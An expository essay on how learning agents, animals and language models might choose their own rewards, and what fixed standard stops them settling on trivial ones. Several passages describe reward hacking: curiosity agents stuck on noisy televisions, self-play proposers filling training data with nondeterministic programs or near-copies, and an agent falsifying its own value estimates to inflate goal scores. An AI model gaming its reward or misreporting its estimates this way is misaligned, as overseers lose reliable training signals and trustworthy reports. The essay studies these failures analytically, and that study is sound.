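Suppose the corridor robot sets itself the subtask of stopping in cell 5, with a bonus of 10. The floor is wet in cells 2 and 3, and the main reward subtracts 1 for entering each of them. A dry detour takes two extra steps. If the subtask ignored the main reward, the robot would go straight through the water, since the bonus is worth 5.90 after five steps and 4.78 after seven. With the main reward included, the direct route is worth 4.37, less than the detour's 4.78, so the robot takes the detour.

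Keeping the main reward affects how the robot carries out a subtask, but doesn't stop it from picking a trivial one, such as stopping in cell 0, which would earn the full bonus immediately. This does less damage than before, though, because the subtask only produces a skill that the robot can use when it plans for the main reward. A skill for standing in cell 0 doesn't help it reach the parcel, so the robot has wasted some practice, but reaching the parcel is still its goal.

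### Whether fixity does the work

A fixed standard can still be useless. If F gave every life a score of 1, it would come from outside the agent and nobody could change it, but every reward function would tie. To rule out a trivial reward, F has to score at least one useful reward in the class higher than the trivial one.

Small differences in what F measures can matter a lot. If Singh and colleagues had scored the lives with late food at step 10,000, when no agent had yet eaten, all 54,000 of their candidates would have scored zero. Zheng and colleagues directly compared scoring the learned reward by what the agent earned over its lifetime with scoring it by what the agent earned in one episode. Both standards were fixed and came from the designers. But in worlds where an agent had to give up earnings in some episodes to find out what the objects were worth, the one-episode standard produced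 worse rewards because it penalised that loss.

None of these experiments tested the effect of fixing F. The agents had no action that could alter F, and nobody compared them with agents that did. The case for fixing F therefore rests on argument. If a hedonistic robot could choose F as well as R, it would pick an F that gives every life the highest possible score, and every R would then be equally good. Adding a further standard to judge F would help only if the robot couldn't choose that standard either. A realistic robot already keeps F fixed because of how it makes decisions.

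Whether the standard comes from outside the agent seems to matter least for avoiding trivial goals. Suppose the robot picked cell 7 at random on its first day and could never change the resulting standard, "spend as many steps as possible in cell 7". It could then try out everyday rewards and reject the constant one, just as it would with a standard from its designer. Gershman goes further and proposes a standard that depends on the agent's own changing state.

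Where the standard comes from matters more to the designer. With the standard it drew, the robot would walk to cell 7 and stay there, three cells short of the parcel.

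## Evolution as the standard that animals cannot change

Animals look like a working example of the proposal. A rat learns which lever brings food and a person learns to want a degree, but neither chose to find food pleasant or pain unpleasant. An animal inherits the brain circuits that compute reward, and these shape the goals it picks up during its life. They could serve as a fixed meta-reward. So could natural selection, which over many generations determines what the circuits reward.

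### Why reward circuits might be closed to learning

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and reward signals for that learning. Byrnes goes further in *Reward Is Not Enough*, where he writes that the brainstem and hypothalamus, the deep regions that he thinks calculate reward, seem to him "more-or-less locked down, doing no learning whatsoever".

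His reason is that a circuit trained to maximize a signal it computes itself would not produce adaptive behaviour. It would signal high reward whether or not the animal had eaten.

Byrnes illustrates a related danger with an imaginary camper called Ned, whose whole brain adjusts itself after each bad event to make that event less likely. Ned hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The adjustment makes him less keen on camping, which is useful. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, or to recognise a spider.

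The argument rules out less than Byrnes's wording suggests. It rules out a circuit that learns from its own output, but a circuit could safely learn from a signal it doesn't compute. Byrnes thinks the amygdala and other areas that help calculate reward have their own training signals, separate from the main reward.

### A formula for hunger

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's model of homeostatic reward shows what a fixed innate rule might look like. Homeostasis is the body's regulation of its internal conditions, such as temperature and stored energy. In the model, each condition $i$ has a current level $h_i$ and a set point $h_i^{*}$. The animal's drive $D$ measures how far its whole internal state $H$ is from the set points, and its reward is the reduction in drive:

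$$D(H)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^{*}-h_i|^{n}\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

The constants $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply drive grows with distance. Suppose only energy matters, its set point is 10, and $n$ and $m$ are 4 and 2, so that drive is the square of the distance. A meal adds 2 units of energy. For an animal with 4 units, the meal lowers drive from 36 to 16, a reward of 20. At 8 units the same meal gives a reward of 4, and at 10 units it gives −4, because the animal has overeaten. The reward for a meal therefore depends on the animal's energy level, even though the rule for calculating it is fixed.

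The animal can't gain by starving itself to enjoy the relief of eating. Dropping from 10 units to 8 gives it a reward of −4, and the meal that restores the 2 units gives it +4, which is discounted because it comes later.

However, the rule works only if the animal cannot change its set point. Three meals would take the hungry animal from 4 units to 10, for a total reward of 36. If it could lower its set point to 4 instead, it would get the same 36 at once without finding any food. It could then keep lowering the set point as its energy fell, and starve to death without feeling hungry.

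### How much these circuits change

Some of the evidence that these circuits are innate comes from counting cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, draws on recent atlases that sort the neurons of the mouse brain by gene activity. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far more distinct cell types than the cortex, cerebellum and other learning areas, which largely repeat the same ones. The preprint's explanation is that a general-purpose learner can grow by copying a standard unit, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs specialised parts. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence and in time with breathing.

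Experiments in rodents support this. Stimulating different groups of cells in these deep regions produces thirst, itch or nausea. This is good evidence that the genome specifies many rewards and aversions in detail, but it doesn't show that experience leaves them unchanged, because a circuit with distinctive cells can still learn.

Several findings show that experience does change them. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which Byrnes revised in January 2026, describes a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes mice more aggressive after they have won many fights. Another circuit in the hypothalamus increases the appetite for salt in rats that have repeatedly run dangerously short of it. A part of the brainstem that directs the eyes towards sights and sounds corrects its aim when an animal wears prism glasses.

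Byrnes therefore makes a narrower claim in this post. He thinks the cortex starts out useless and learns a complicated model from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth and contain a few settings that change in particular ways under certain conditions, such as a running count of fights won. *Cellular Scaling Laws* adds that puberty, body fat and social dominance alter the strength of competing drives.

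A reward rule that includes a counter can still be fixed, because the count is just another input. But an animal can affect the count. A mouse that fought only weak opponents would become more aggressive, so by Armstrong and colleagues' test it could influence its own future drives. It still can't decide how winning changes it, which is what matters for the meta-reward proposal.

### A slow test around a fast learner

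The reward circuits are fixed only for a lifetime, and something has to determine what they reward. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen describes animals, companies and some AI systems as learners with two levels. The outer level is a slow test against reality, which a learner can fail by dying, going bankrupt or not reproducing. The inner level learns much faster from a substitute measure that may be wrong, but the outer test limits how wrong it can get.

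The outer test is slow because it provides so little information. Branwen imagines running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. After millions or billions of decisions, the owner receives a single bit and can't tell which decisions mattered. At one bit per company, picking one of Singh and colleagues' 54,000 candidate reward functions would take at least 16 companies, even if each result halved the number of remaining candidates.

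An inherited level can supply what no individual has time to learn. *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?* (Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a simulated gambler that has 100 turns to choose among ten options with different payouts. Half the weight in its choices comes from a learner that starts from nothing. The other half comes from an inherited network, trained over 500,000 earlier lives, that receives the gambler's past choices but not their payouts.

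In one version, the first option always paid about 10 and the rest averaged around zero. The inherited network favoured the first option from the first turn, and the gambler earned an average of 999.9, close to the maximum. A gambler that chose at random half the time earned 532.7. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that motivation that doesn't depend on rewards received during life must come from adaptation across generations, because nothing else could make it track what is useful. In their simulation, though, they chose the total payout as the upper-level score.

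A fixed outer test doesn't guarantee improvement. Branwen points out that evolution needs copying as well as variation and selection. Companies vary, and bankruptcy removes the bad ones, but a good company can't reproduce itself reliably. A new division may have none of the traits that made its parent successful. He argues that the average company is therefore little more efficient than it was 50 years ago, apart from gains from new technology. A meta-reward likewise needs some process that keeps the reward functions it selects and passes them on intact.

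### Rewards inherited from a mother

Bailey built a simulation in which reward functions are copied, varied and tested by survival alone. Round creatures called Ents live for up to 200 simulated seconds in a world with plants to eat. Moving, growing and staying alive use energy, and an Ent that loses too much body mass dies. Two Ents produce a child by touching when one of them is ready to be a mother.

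An Ent's reward has seven components, each weighted by a coefficient: food eaten, children produced, pain, and gains in each of four "currencies", one of which is coins. At the start, a child was worth 1, a coin 0.3 and early death −1. Coins are useless, and collecting them takes time and energy.

A child inherits two things from its mother for every component except pain: the coefficient, and an expectation of how much reward of that kind an Ent should have accumulated by each age. Let $A_i$ be the reward of kind $i$ that the mother has accumulated when she gives birth at age τ, and $E_i(\tau)$ what she inherited as her expectation for that age. She passes on

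$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \beta_i\,\mathrm{sign}\big(A_i-E_i(\tau)\big), \qquad E_i'(\tau) = E_i(\tau)+\alpha_i\,\mathrm{sign}\big(A_i-E_i(\tau)\big)$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are small fixed steps. For coins, β is 0.0114. A mother with a coefficient of 0.3 who has collected more coin reward than expected passes on 0.3114, and one who has collected less passes on 0.2886. Bailey calls this method RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation.

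The first challenge was a rising supply of falling coins. In preliminary runs with fixed behaviour, populations always survived when up to 30 coins fell every 10 seconds, and always died out at 50 or more. Bailey then started populations at 10 coins every 10 seconds and raised the supply steadily, to either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds. Runs lasted up to 20,000 seconds. He varied whether the Ents kept learning, whether their rewards changed, and whether their bodies evolved. The table shows how many populations survived.

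| Condition | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fixed behaviour, evolving bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, fixed rewards, evolving bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, RULE | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learning, RULE, evolving bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Populations that learned with fixed rewards survived about 50% longer than those with fixed behaviour, but they all collapsed. Under RULE, when bodies did not change, the coefficient for coins fell to 0.03 or 0.04 in the surviving populations, while those for food and children stayed near their original values. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mates for them.

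Bailey notes that the Ents could have earned more reward under the original reward function by taking fewer coins, living longer and having more children. But they collected so many coins that they died out before they discovered this. As with the short-sighted bird, changing the reward made up for a limit on learning.

In the second challenge, picking up a coin affected the body directly. "Vitamins" added energy and made reproduction more likely, and "poisons" did the opposite. All 12 populations with vitamins survived. Their coefficient for collecting vitamins rose to its maximum of 1, within about 4,000 seconds for strong vitamins and 8,000 for weak ones. Their coefficient for eating dropped well below its starting value. With weak poison and a slow rise in supply, 9 of 12 populations survived and nearly stopped collecting it. With strong poison and a fast rise, all 12 died out. The dose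 and the speed changed together, so it is unclear from this comparison which was fatal.

The third challenge tested whether Ents could come to value something new. Bailey trained a population that had never met coins, set the coin coefficient to 0.001, and then introduced either coins or vitamins. The coefficient stayed around zero for coins but climbed to 1 for vitamins after about 15,000 seconds. However, the designer had already included a term for this reward in the function. Bailey leaves open how an Ent could add a term of its own.

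### Whether survival is a fixed meta-reward

Bailey doubts that anyone could find a unique measure of success for an animal in an ecosystem, but in his world some reward functions still win out over others. An Ent that spends its life pursuing coins tends to have fewer children, so it passes on fewer copies of its coefficients. No Ent can change how much energy movement uses or when starvation kills. If a meta-reward is any standard by which some reward functions win out over others, these rules amount to a fixed one.

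The updating formula alone would be a poor substitute for evolution, because it strengthens the reward for whatever a mother got more of than expected, whether or not it was useful. As the coin supply rose, some family lines collected more coins and passed on higher coin coefficients, as a chooser that ranks rewards by the amount collected would do. Those lines shrank because their members had fewer children.

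It is less clear how much the mothers' experience contributed, because none of the conditions let the coefficients mutate at random. Random changes filtered by survival might have worked too. Unlike animals, the Ents share a single learned policy, which doesn't take an individual's coefficients as input. An Ent born with a low coin coefficient therefore doesn't behave differently from its neighbours straight away. Its rewards affect behaviour only by shifting what the whole population learns, which is why Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

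This standard gives different rankings in different surroundings, unlike a count of worms or parcels. A coin coefficient of 0.3 did no harm when 10 coins fell every 10 seconds, and the designer didn't have to foresee the flood for the ranking to change. But survival can also favour several quite different outcomes. When bodies evolved and the coin supply rose slowly, the Ents became smaller, shorter-lived and so numerous that together they could collect a great many coins without dying out.

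The standard applies to the population, not to any individual. Each Ent inherits one reward function and learns from it, like an ordinary reinforcement learner, and never compares it with others. The simulation also offered no truly trivial reward, since every component depended on some event, and Bailey capped the coefficients and fixed the weight of pain. He looked for signs that the Ents were inflating their own rewards under constant conditions and found no systematic rise, but these limits would have restrained them anyway.

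A bug from early in the project shows the difference between survival and a designer's purpose. A wrong sign in the formula for the cost of movement gave Ents energy for travelling backwards, so they learned to reverse in tight circles as fast as possible instead of eating. They were doing well by the rules of that world, and their behaviour was a mistake only by Bailey's standard.

### Addiction, renunciation and contraception

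Human behaviour tests the analogy harder, because people can do things to their own rewards that most animals can't.

An addictive drug produces reward without the benefit that the reward evolved to track. The person has given the innate rule a false input without rewriting it, like the robot that put a photograph in front of its camera. Closing the reward circuits to learning does not protect people from this. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* describes patients who neglect activities they used to enjoy, and put up with harms such as social isolation, to keep using a drug.

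Medicine can also act on the circuits themselves. The preprint reports recent success in treating addiction with GLP-1 receptor agonists, drugs that act on hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem as well as on learning areas. It also cites patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus. An animal's innate reward is therefore fixed mainly because the animal can't do anything to change it. Someone who takes a drug to stop craving another drug can, and seems to be judging one of their rewards by something else they care about.

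People can fast for weeks or take vows of celibacy without changing the innate standard. A person on hunger strike still gets hungry. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, the set point stays the same and the drive keeps growing, while the person acts on some other motive. *Cellular Scaling Laws* counts compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives, so that motive could also be innate, or learned from innate rewards.

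That reply is plausible, but if any sacrifice can be attributed to some innate drive, no behaviour could count against the theory. Better evidence against it would be a case in which long practice changed the drive itself, so that the hunger or desire faded without the body's needs being met. People adapt to their circumstances in ways that change what satisfies them, which suggests that experience changes some part of the standard.

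Contraception separates the two natural standards, innate reward and number of descendants. A couple who use it still get all the innate rewards of sex and companionship, but they may leave far fewer descendants. Selection gave people rewards that used to lead to descendants, but never the goal of leaving them. The two standards can also diverge without any cleverness on the animal's part. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate has warmed, the plants have begun growing earlier, but the caribou still arrive at the same time of year.

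Selection may eventually close such gaps, for instance if people with a stronger wish for children have more of them, but that takes generations. Until then, the outer standard does not control what an individual does. If a designer relied on a meta-reward of this kind, the agents would likewise pursue the rewards that had served the designer's purpose in the past, and could go on doing so long after those rewards had stopped serving it.

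## Whether the standard can come from the agent itself

Natural selection provides an external standard for an animal's rewards, and it takes generations to act. A rival proposal is to compute the standard from the agent's own learning, for example from how badly it predicts what it sees or how fast its skills improve. The designer wouldn't have to name a task, and the standard would change as the agent learned. To work as a meta-reward, it would still have to rank useful rewards above trivial ones, which the simplest versions fail to do.

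### Minimising surprise

Suppose an agent prefers whatever surprises it least. The surprise of an observation o is −ln P(o | m), where m is the agent's model of the world. An observation with a probability of 0.5 under the model has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to keep surprise low in the long run.

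The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats a common objection, that a creature with this motive would never leave a dark room, because nothing happens there and it would soon predict everything it saw.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* replies that the objection confuses how varied a creature's observations are with how unlikely they are under its model. The model can include innate expectations, such as not being short of sugar or water. Suppose it gives darkness a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among ten daylight scenes. Each daylight scene then has a surprise of 2.3, while darkness has a surprise of 6.9, even if it never changes. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers Godfrey-Smith in the same way, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might well expect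 to spend long periods in the dark.

This reply works only because the creature has innate expectations, and those expectations have to withstand experience. If the creature gave them the weight of 1,000 past observations and updated them by counting, then after 99 steps in the dark it would find darkness less surprising than any daylight scene.

Another reply is that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and rewards outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects this, because an agent that expects to live in the dark would be equally "optimistic" in staying there. A creature stays out of the dark room because of an expectation it can't unlearn, which is much like an inherited reward.

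### Seeking surprise

The opposite rule rewards an agent for its prediction errors. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this rule to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. A corridor robot with such a reward would stop earning reward in each cell once it could predict the view from there, and would move on.

An agent rewarded for its own prediction errors would not lose interest in a television showing random pictures, because it could never learn to predict them. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by adding a television to a simulated maze, where it changed channels at random when the agent took an action. With the television there, curious agents learned to reach the maze's goal much more slowly, though in long runs some eventually reached it consistently. According to the paper, an agent will also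 keep making errors in a world that isn't random if it learns badly, has too simple a model or sees only part of its surroundings.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats the problem as reward hacking. The curiosity reward is meant to reflect how much the agent can learn by looking, but the agent can learn nothing from random pictures, and its prediction error never falls.

Traps like this can keep an agent from learning much at all. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a grid of 900 cells, half of which show 200 random bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, agents using one of Schmidhuber's 1991 curiosity rewards had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, about as high as the unavoidable error on the random ones. Agents using another of his 1991 rewards had an average error of 2.94 on the predictable cells.

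One fix is to count only prediction errors about things the agent can affect. *How to Stay Curious* reports that this fails when the agent has a remote control, because the agent then causes the unpredictable changes itself.

### Rewarding progress

The first proposed solution to the noisy television was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself:

$$\text{learning progress} = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

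Here e is the agent's average squared error. If the agent predicts a fair coin with a probability of one half, its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, so its progress is zero. In a dark room it already predicts correctly, so its progress is also zero. The standard therefore gives no reward in either of these trivial cases. If the agent's error about a new place falls from 0.25 to 0.04, it receives a reward of 0.21.

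It is hard to measure, though. Gershman notes that errors in predicting sensory input can be very noisy. Suppose an agent compares its average squared error over ten readings with the average over the next ten, and the readings contain random noise with a variance of 1. Even if the agent learns nothing, the difference between the two averages will have a standard deviation of 0.63. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 400 readings in each average.

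An agent can also make real progress on something useless. *BAMDP Shaping* warns that an agent with a repaired curiosity reward could ignore a television that switches between a few preset pictures, yet get stuck forever in front of one that always shows new pictures. Similarly, a robot rewarded for progress could memorise random telephone numbers indefinitely.

If only improvements counted, the robot could gain reward by forgetting a number and learning it again. Counting losses as well prevents this, because forgetting then subtracts as much reward as relearning adds. Similarly, Keramati and Gutkin's animal gains nothing by starving itself before a meal.

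### Paying for goals that are hard but achievable

Difficulty is easier to measure than progress, because a system only has to attempt a task several times and count the successes. *Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) divides an agent into a teacher and a student. The teacher picks a tile in a grid of rooms, and the student has to change its contents, for example by moving there or opening a door. The teacher earns a reward if the student takes at least t* steps to succeed, and a penalty if the student is faster or never succeeds. The threshold t* rises by one whenever the student has succeeded in more than t* steps ten times in a row.

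The teacher gains nothing from setting a goal that the student reaches immediately. The student gets more reward for reaching a goal sooner, so it has no incentive to delay and make easy goals look hard. On some of the hardest of six test tasks, this was the only method that earned any of the task's own reward. The designers supplied the test for a changed tile, the rule for raising t*, and the task reward, which the teacher and student both also received.

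Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a similar rule for a language model that plays both parts. As proposer, it writes small programming tasks, such as predicting a program's output. As solver, it attempts them. If it solves a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1 \end{cases}$$

If the solver attempts a task eight times, the proposer's reward is 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four, and zero for none or eight. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest tasks that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Python computes the correct answers and runs each program twice, and the system rejects any program whose output changes.

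A coding model with seven billion parameters improved its average score on outside tests of coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4 after training only on tasks it had written. The reward for difficulty seems to explain little of this gain. In an experiment with a related model, training both the task writer and the solver gave a score of 46.8, while training only the solver gave 45.4.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, had one model invent theorems for another to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. When the inventor's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, longer training led it to produce long, convoluted theorems that did little to improve the solver. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or".

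Bailey and colleagues prevented this with a third model, the Guide, which scores each invented theorem for clarity and for relevance to a target theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved. They adjusted the Guide's instructions after reading many flawed examples, and did not train it through self-play. With the Guide, the solver was projected to eventually prove 7% more targets, out of 3,323, than with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The inventor still learned, but it could not alter the Guide or the targets.

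Newer systems address the same weakness in other ways. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a format check and a penalty for repetition, since rewarding difficulty alone may lead to malformed or near-duplicate tasks. *OpenSIR* (2025) rewards diversity, and its self-written problems covered 5,914 concepts with that reward and 3,328 without it. *SCOPE* (2026) requires tasks to draw on a source document, but without quality checks the task-writer drifted to generic tasks unrelated to the document.

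*Skill Self-Play* (2026) discusses a reward of 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the solver's success rate, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. It reports that this reward alone often leads to ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, so it adds a filter. Guessing a coin toss would earn the maximum, since the solver can't predict the result and will be right half the time. A measure of difficulty can therefore have the noisy-television problem of rewarding randomness that can't be learned.

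In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a language model produced such tasks. The model wrote programs as the proposer and predicted their output as the solver, and a check admitted a program for training only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With this check, accuracy rose from about 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71 under every reward tested. Without it, accuracy fell to 0.007 or less, even when the solver's reward depended on the program's real output. The proposer had filled the training data with programs whose output depended on accidents such as random ordering inside Python.

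Pu and colleagues repeated the test in a small artificial language in which every program has one definite output. Without the check, solvers rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting accuracy. The language ruled out ambiguous tasks, and the proposer could not change that either.

### Measuring progress on chosen problems

A goal-setter can instead earn reward for how much its tasks improve the solver. *GASP* (2026) describes a system called SOAR, in which a teacher writes questions for a student and is rewarded for how much the student improves on a set of hard, real problems. This reward is close to the designer's purpose, but the system has to train and test the student repeatedly, and if the real problems are very hard, the student may show no measurable improvement.

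*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement without the extra training. It calculates how training on a proposed task would change the solver's parameters and how training on a set of reference problems would change them. These two changes are the gradients $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r=\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

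A task scores 1 if it changes the solver in the same direction as the reference problems do, and 0 if it changes the solver in an unrelated direction. With 32 mathematics problems and their solutions as the reference, this reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.65 on mathematics. The gain in mathematics is no larger than the spread between runs. In a single run, training only the solver scored 48.0% on mathematics, about the same as the 47.7% with Absolute Zero's reward.

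In a second experiment, the reference came from the solver's own work. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and earned reward for inventing theorems whose proofs would change the solver in the same direction. By iteration 75, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies of the one it had been shown, many with only the names changed. With a reward for difficulty, fewer than 1% were near-copies. Multiplying the reward for matching the direction of change by a measure of how far the wording differed from the theorem shown reduced the copying.

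*CompassPlay* attributes the copying to the proposer having seen the reference. The two experiments also differed in subject and model, so they don't show that a self-made reference is worse in itself. But an agent that computes its own standard can usually see it, and a proposer that can see the standard can copy it.

### Gershman's expected prediction error

Gershman's proposal uses errors in predicting reward instead of errors in predicting what the agent sees. He describes goal choice as a decision process above the ordinary task. At the lower level, the agent acts in the world and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is in its goal state g. At the upper level, each action is choosing a goal. The upper state is a pair (g, ω), where ω is the features of the agent that influence the choice, such as what it has learned. A *subjective function* is the value function of this upper process. Because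 it depends on ω, two agents in the same place can rank the same goals differently.

He wants a subjective function to meet five criteria:

1. The agent should cover a wide range of goals and not cycle among a few.
2. It should expand that range efficiently, by choosing goals it can achieve and moving on once it has achieved them.
3. The function should reuse calculations the agent already needs for its task.
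4. The agent should not be able to game the function by deceiving itself.
5. The function should not depend on awkward design choices, such as whether hunger is part of the state.

Ranking goals by value fails the first criterion, since the agent keeps choosing the nearest goal. Gershman replaces each reward in the value formula with a prediction error, the difference between what the agent gets and what it expected. Let V̂ be the agent's own estimate of value. The error at step t and the score of a goal are

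$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t)+\gamma\hat V_g(s_{t+1})-\hat V_g(s_t), \qquad U_g(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t\Big]=V_g(s)-\hat V_g(s)$$

Most terms in the sum cancel. The first error contains +γV̂(s₁), and the second, after discounting, contains −γV̂(s₁). Every later estimate cancels in the same way, leaving V, the sum of the rewards, minus the initial estimate. This assumes that V̂ stays within bounds and changes slowly, if at all, while the agent pursues the goal.

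Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 0 and γ is 0.9. It has mastered reaching cells 0 to 4 and partly learned to reach cell 5. It has never tried to reach the other cells, and its estimates for them are zero.

| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 (already there) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cell 4 (mastered) | 6.56 | 6.56 | 0 |
| Cell 5 (partly learned) | 5.90 | 4.00 | 1.90 |
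| Cell 6 (untried) | 5.31 | 0 | 5.31 |
| Cell 10 (untried, with the parcel) | 3.49 | 0 | 3.49 |
| A cell behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Standing still has the highest value but scores zero, because the robot already expects that value. It chooses cell 6 instead. Once it has mastered that goal, cell 7 is one step away and scores 9, so the robot works its way along the corridor.

For the same reason, the robot gains nothing in the long run by making everything rewarding. Under the constant reward, V is 10 everywhere, and U falls to zero as V̂ rises to 10. But V̂ starts at zero, so the constant reward initially scores 10, more than any goal in the table. If the robot stands still and learns at a rate of 0.1, each step closes 1% of the gap between V̂ and V, and the score takes 63 steps to fall below that of cell 6. A robot that could keep inventing constant rewards, each with a new estimate starting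 at zero, could repeat this forever. To prevent that, its estimates would have to carry over from one constant reward to the next.

Many earlier methods reward prediction errors of either sign, so their agents may seek out unpleasant surprises. Gershman's agent seeks only goals that turn out better than it expected. It counts errors in predicting reward, not errors in predicting what it will see, so random pictures don't attract it.

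It is harder to explain how the agent can know U before it tries a goal. If V̂ is its best estimate of V, its best estimate of U is always zero. So it needs a second forecast of which goals will turn out better than V̂ implies, perhaps based on how similar goals turned out before. Gershman says the upper level must make such predictions, but acknowledges that the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm. He hasn't tested how well the framework covers a large set of goals.

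### Evidence from people

The idea fits several psychological findings that Gershman collects. People quickly get used to good things, a tendency called hedonic adaptation. Lottery winners are not generally happier than other people and take less pleasure in everyday events. In a gambling task, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. People often prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower.

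Studies of play address goal choice more directly. When researchers asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil, most took one within easy reach. Children asked to make a game of it tended to choose pencils they had to jump to reach. Adults and children also prefer tasks they are improving at.

These results suggest that surprise and improvement influence what people enjoy and choose, but learning progress would also explain many of the results. Some of the explanations are also flexible. In Gershman's account, people avoid information when their estimates are too optimistic and seek it when their estimates are too pessimistic, so testing the account would require measuring those estimates separately. He leaves it to future experiments to test whether the formula can quantitatively predict which goals people choose.

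### An agent that keeps its expectations low

If the robot could hold every estimate at zero, U would equal V and the nearest goal would again score highest. It could raise its own score further by holding the estimate for cell 0 at −100, which would give standing still a score of 110.

Gershman replies that if an agent slows its learning to keep its errors large, it will also lower its value. This is true for distant goals. The robot uses its estimates to find its way, so if they all stay at zero, it can't learn the route to the parcel.

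The reply is much weaker for trivial goals. If the robot stays where it is whenever its estimates tie, cell 0 remains worth 10. If it breaks ties by choosing at random between moving left, moving right and staying, it will wander off, and cell 0 will be worth only about 4.3. The constant reward, which is the one that most needs excluding, is worth 10 whether or not the robot learns anything.

The robot could also keep two sets of estimates, accurate ones for choosing actions and false ones for choosing goals. It would then lose no value even on distant goals. Gershman's design uses the same estimate at both levels, which prevents this only if the agent can't make a second copy.

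Gershman also considers a mixture of value and surprise, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

$$wV+(1-w)U = V-(1-w)\hat V$$

The mixture lets an agent prefer valuable goals even when it has nothing left to learn, but it also makes trivial goals somewhat attractive again. When w is 0.1, standing still in a mastered cell scores 1, and an untried goal scores higher only if it is at most 21 cells away. Gershman suggests that people may differ in this weight, and so in how easily they deceive themselves.

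Whether an agent would falsify its estimates depends on how it judges the change. It gains nothing by falsifying them if it scores the future by its present formula with honest estimates, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. But an upper level that learns by trial and error from the scores it receives could gradually come to falsify them without planning to, because goals at which the agent learns badly would keep scoring well.

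### What still has to stay fixed

Gershman's standard takes its inputs from the agent, but the agent doesn't choose the formula. Like F, the formula has to be something the agent can't change or has no incentive to change. The same is true of the rule for updating V̂, because otherwise the agent could falsify the number that goes into the formula without changing the formula itself.

A designer could check for this by comparing V̂ with the rewards the agent actually collects. If the agent learns and reports its estimates honestly, the gap closes as it repeats a goal, so a gap that persists means the agent is either falsifying its estimates or failing to learn. The record of rewards used for this check would have to be beyond the agent's control.

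Even with an honest estimate, the formula gives the parcel no special importance. The robot would eventually choose cell 10, learn to reach it and then stop choosing it, as it would with any other cell. A standard that rewards new achievements can keep an agent busy for a lifetime without making it useful to anyone else. One of Gershman's examples of human goal choice is Bruce Masters, who set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs.

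## Language models that reward themselves

Most of the evidence on learners that compute their own reward comes from language models. In these experiments, researchers fix the reward formula, but the model being trained produces the numbers that go into it. An agent that used Gershman's formula and could falsify its own estimates would also be rewarded according to numbers it produced itself.

### Rewards from agreement and confidence

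Ordinary reinforcement learning for mathematics needs an answer key. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program scores each one 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Training then raises the probability of the solutions that scored above the group's average.

Majority voting replaces the key with the model's most common answer. If five of eight solutions end in 12 and three end in 15, the five earn 1 whether or not 12 is correct. For N solutions with final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, the reward for solution $i$ is

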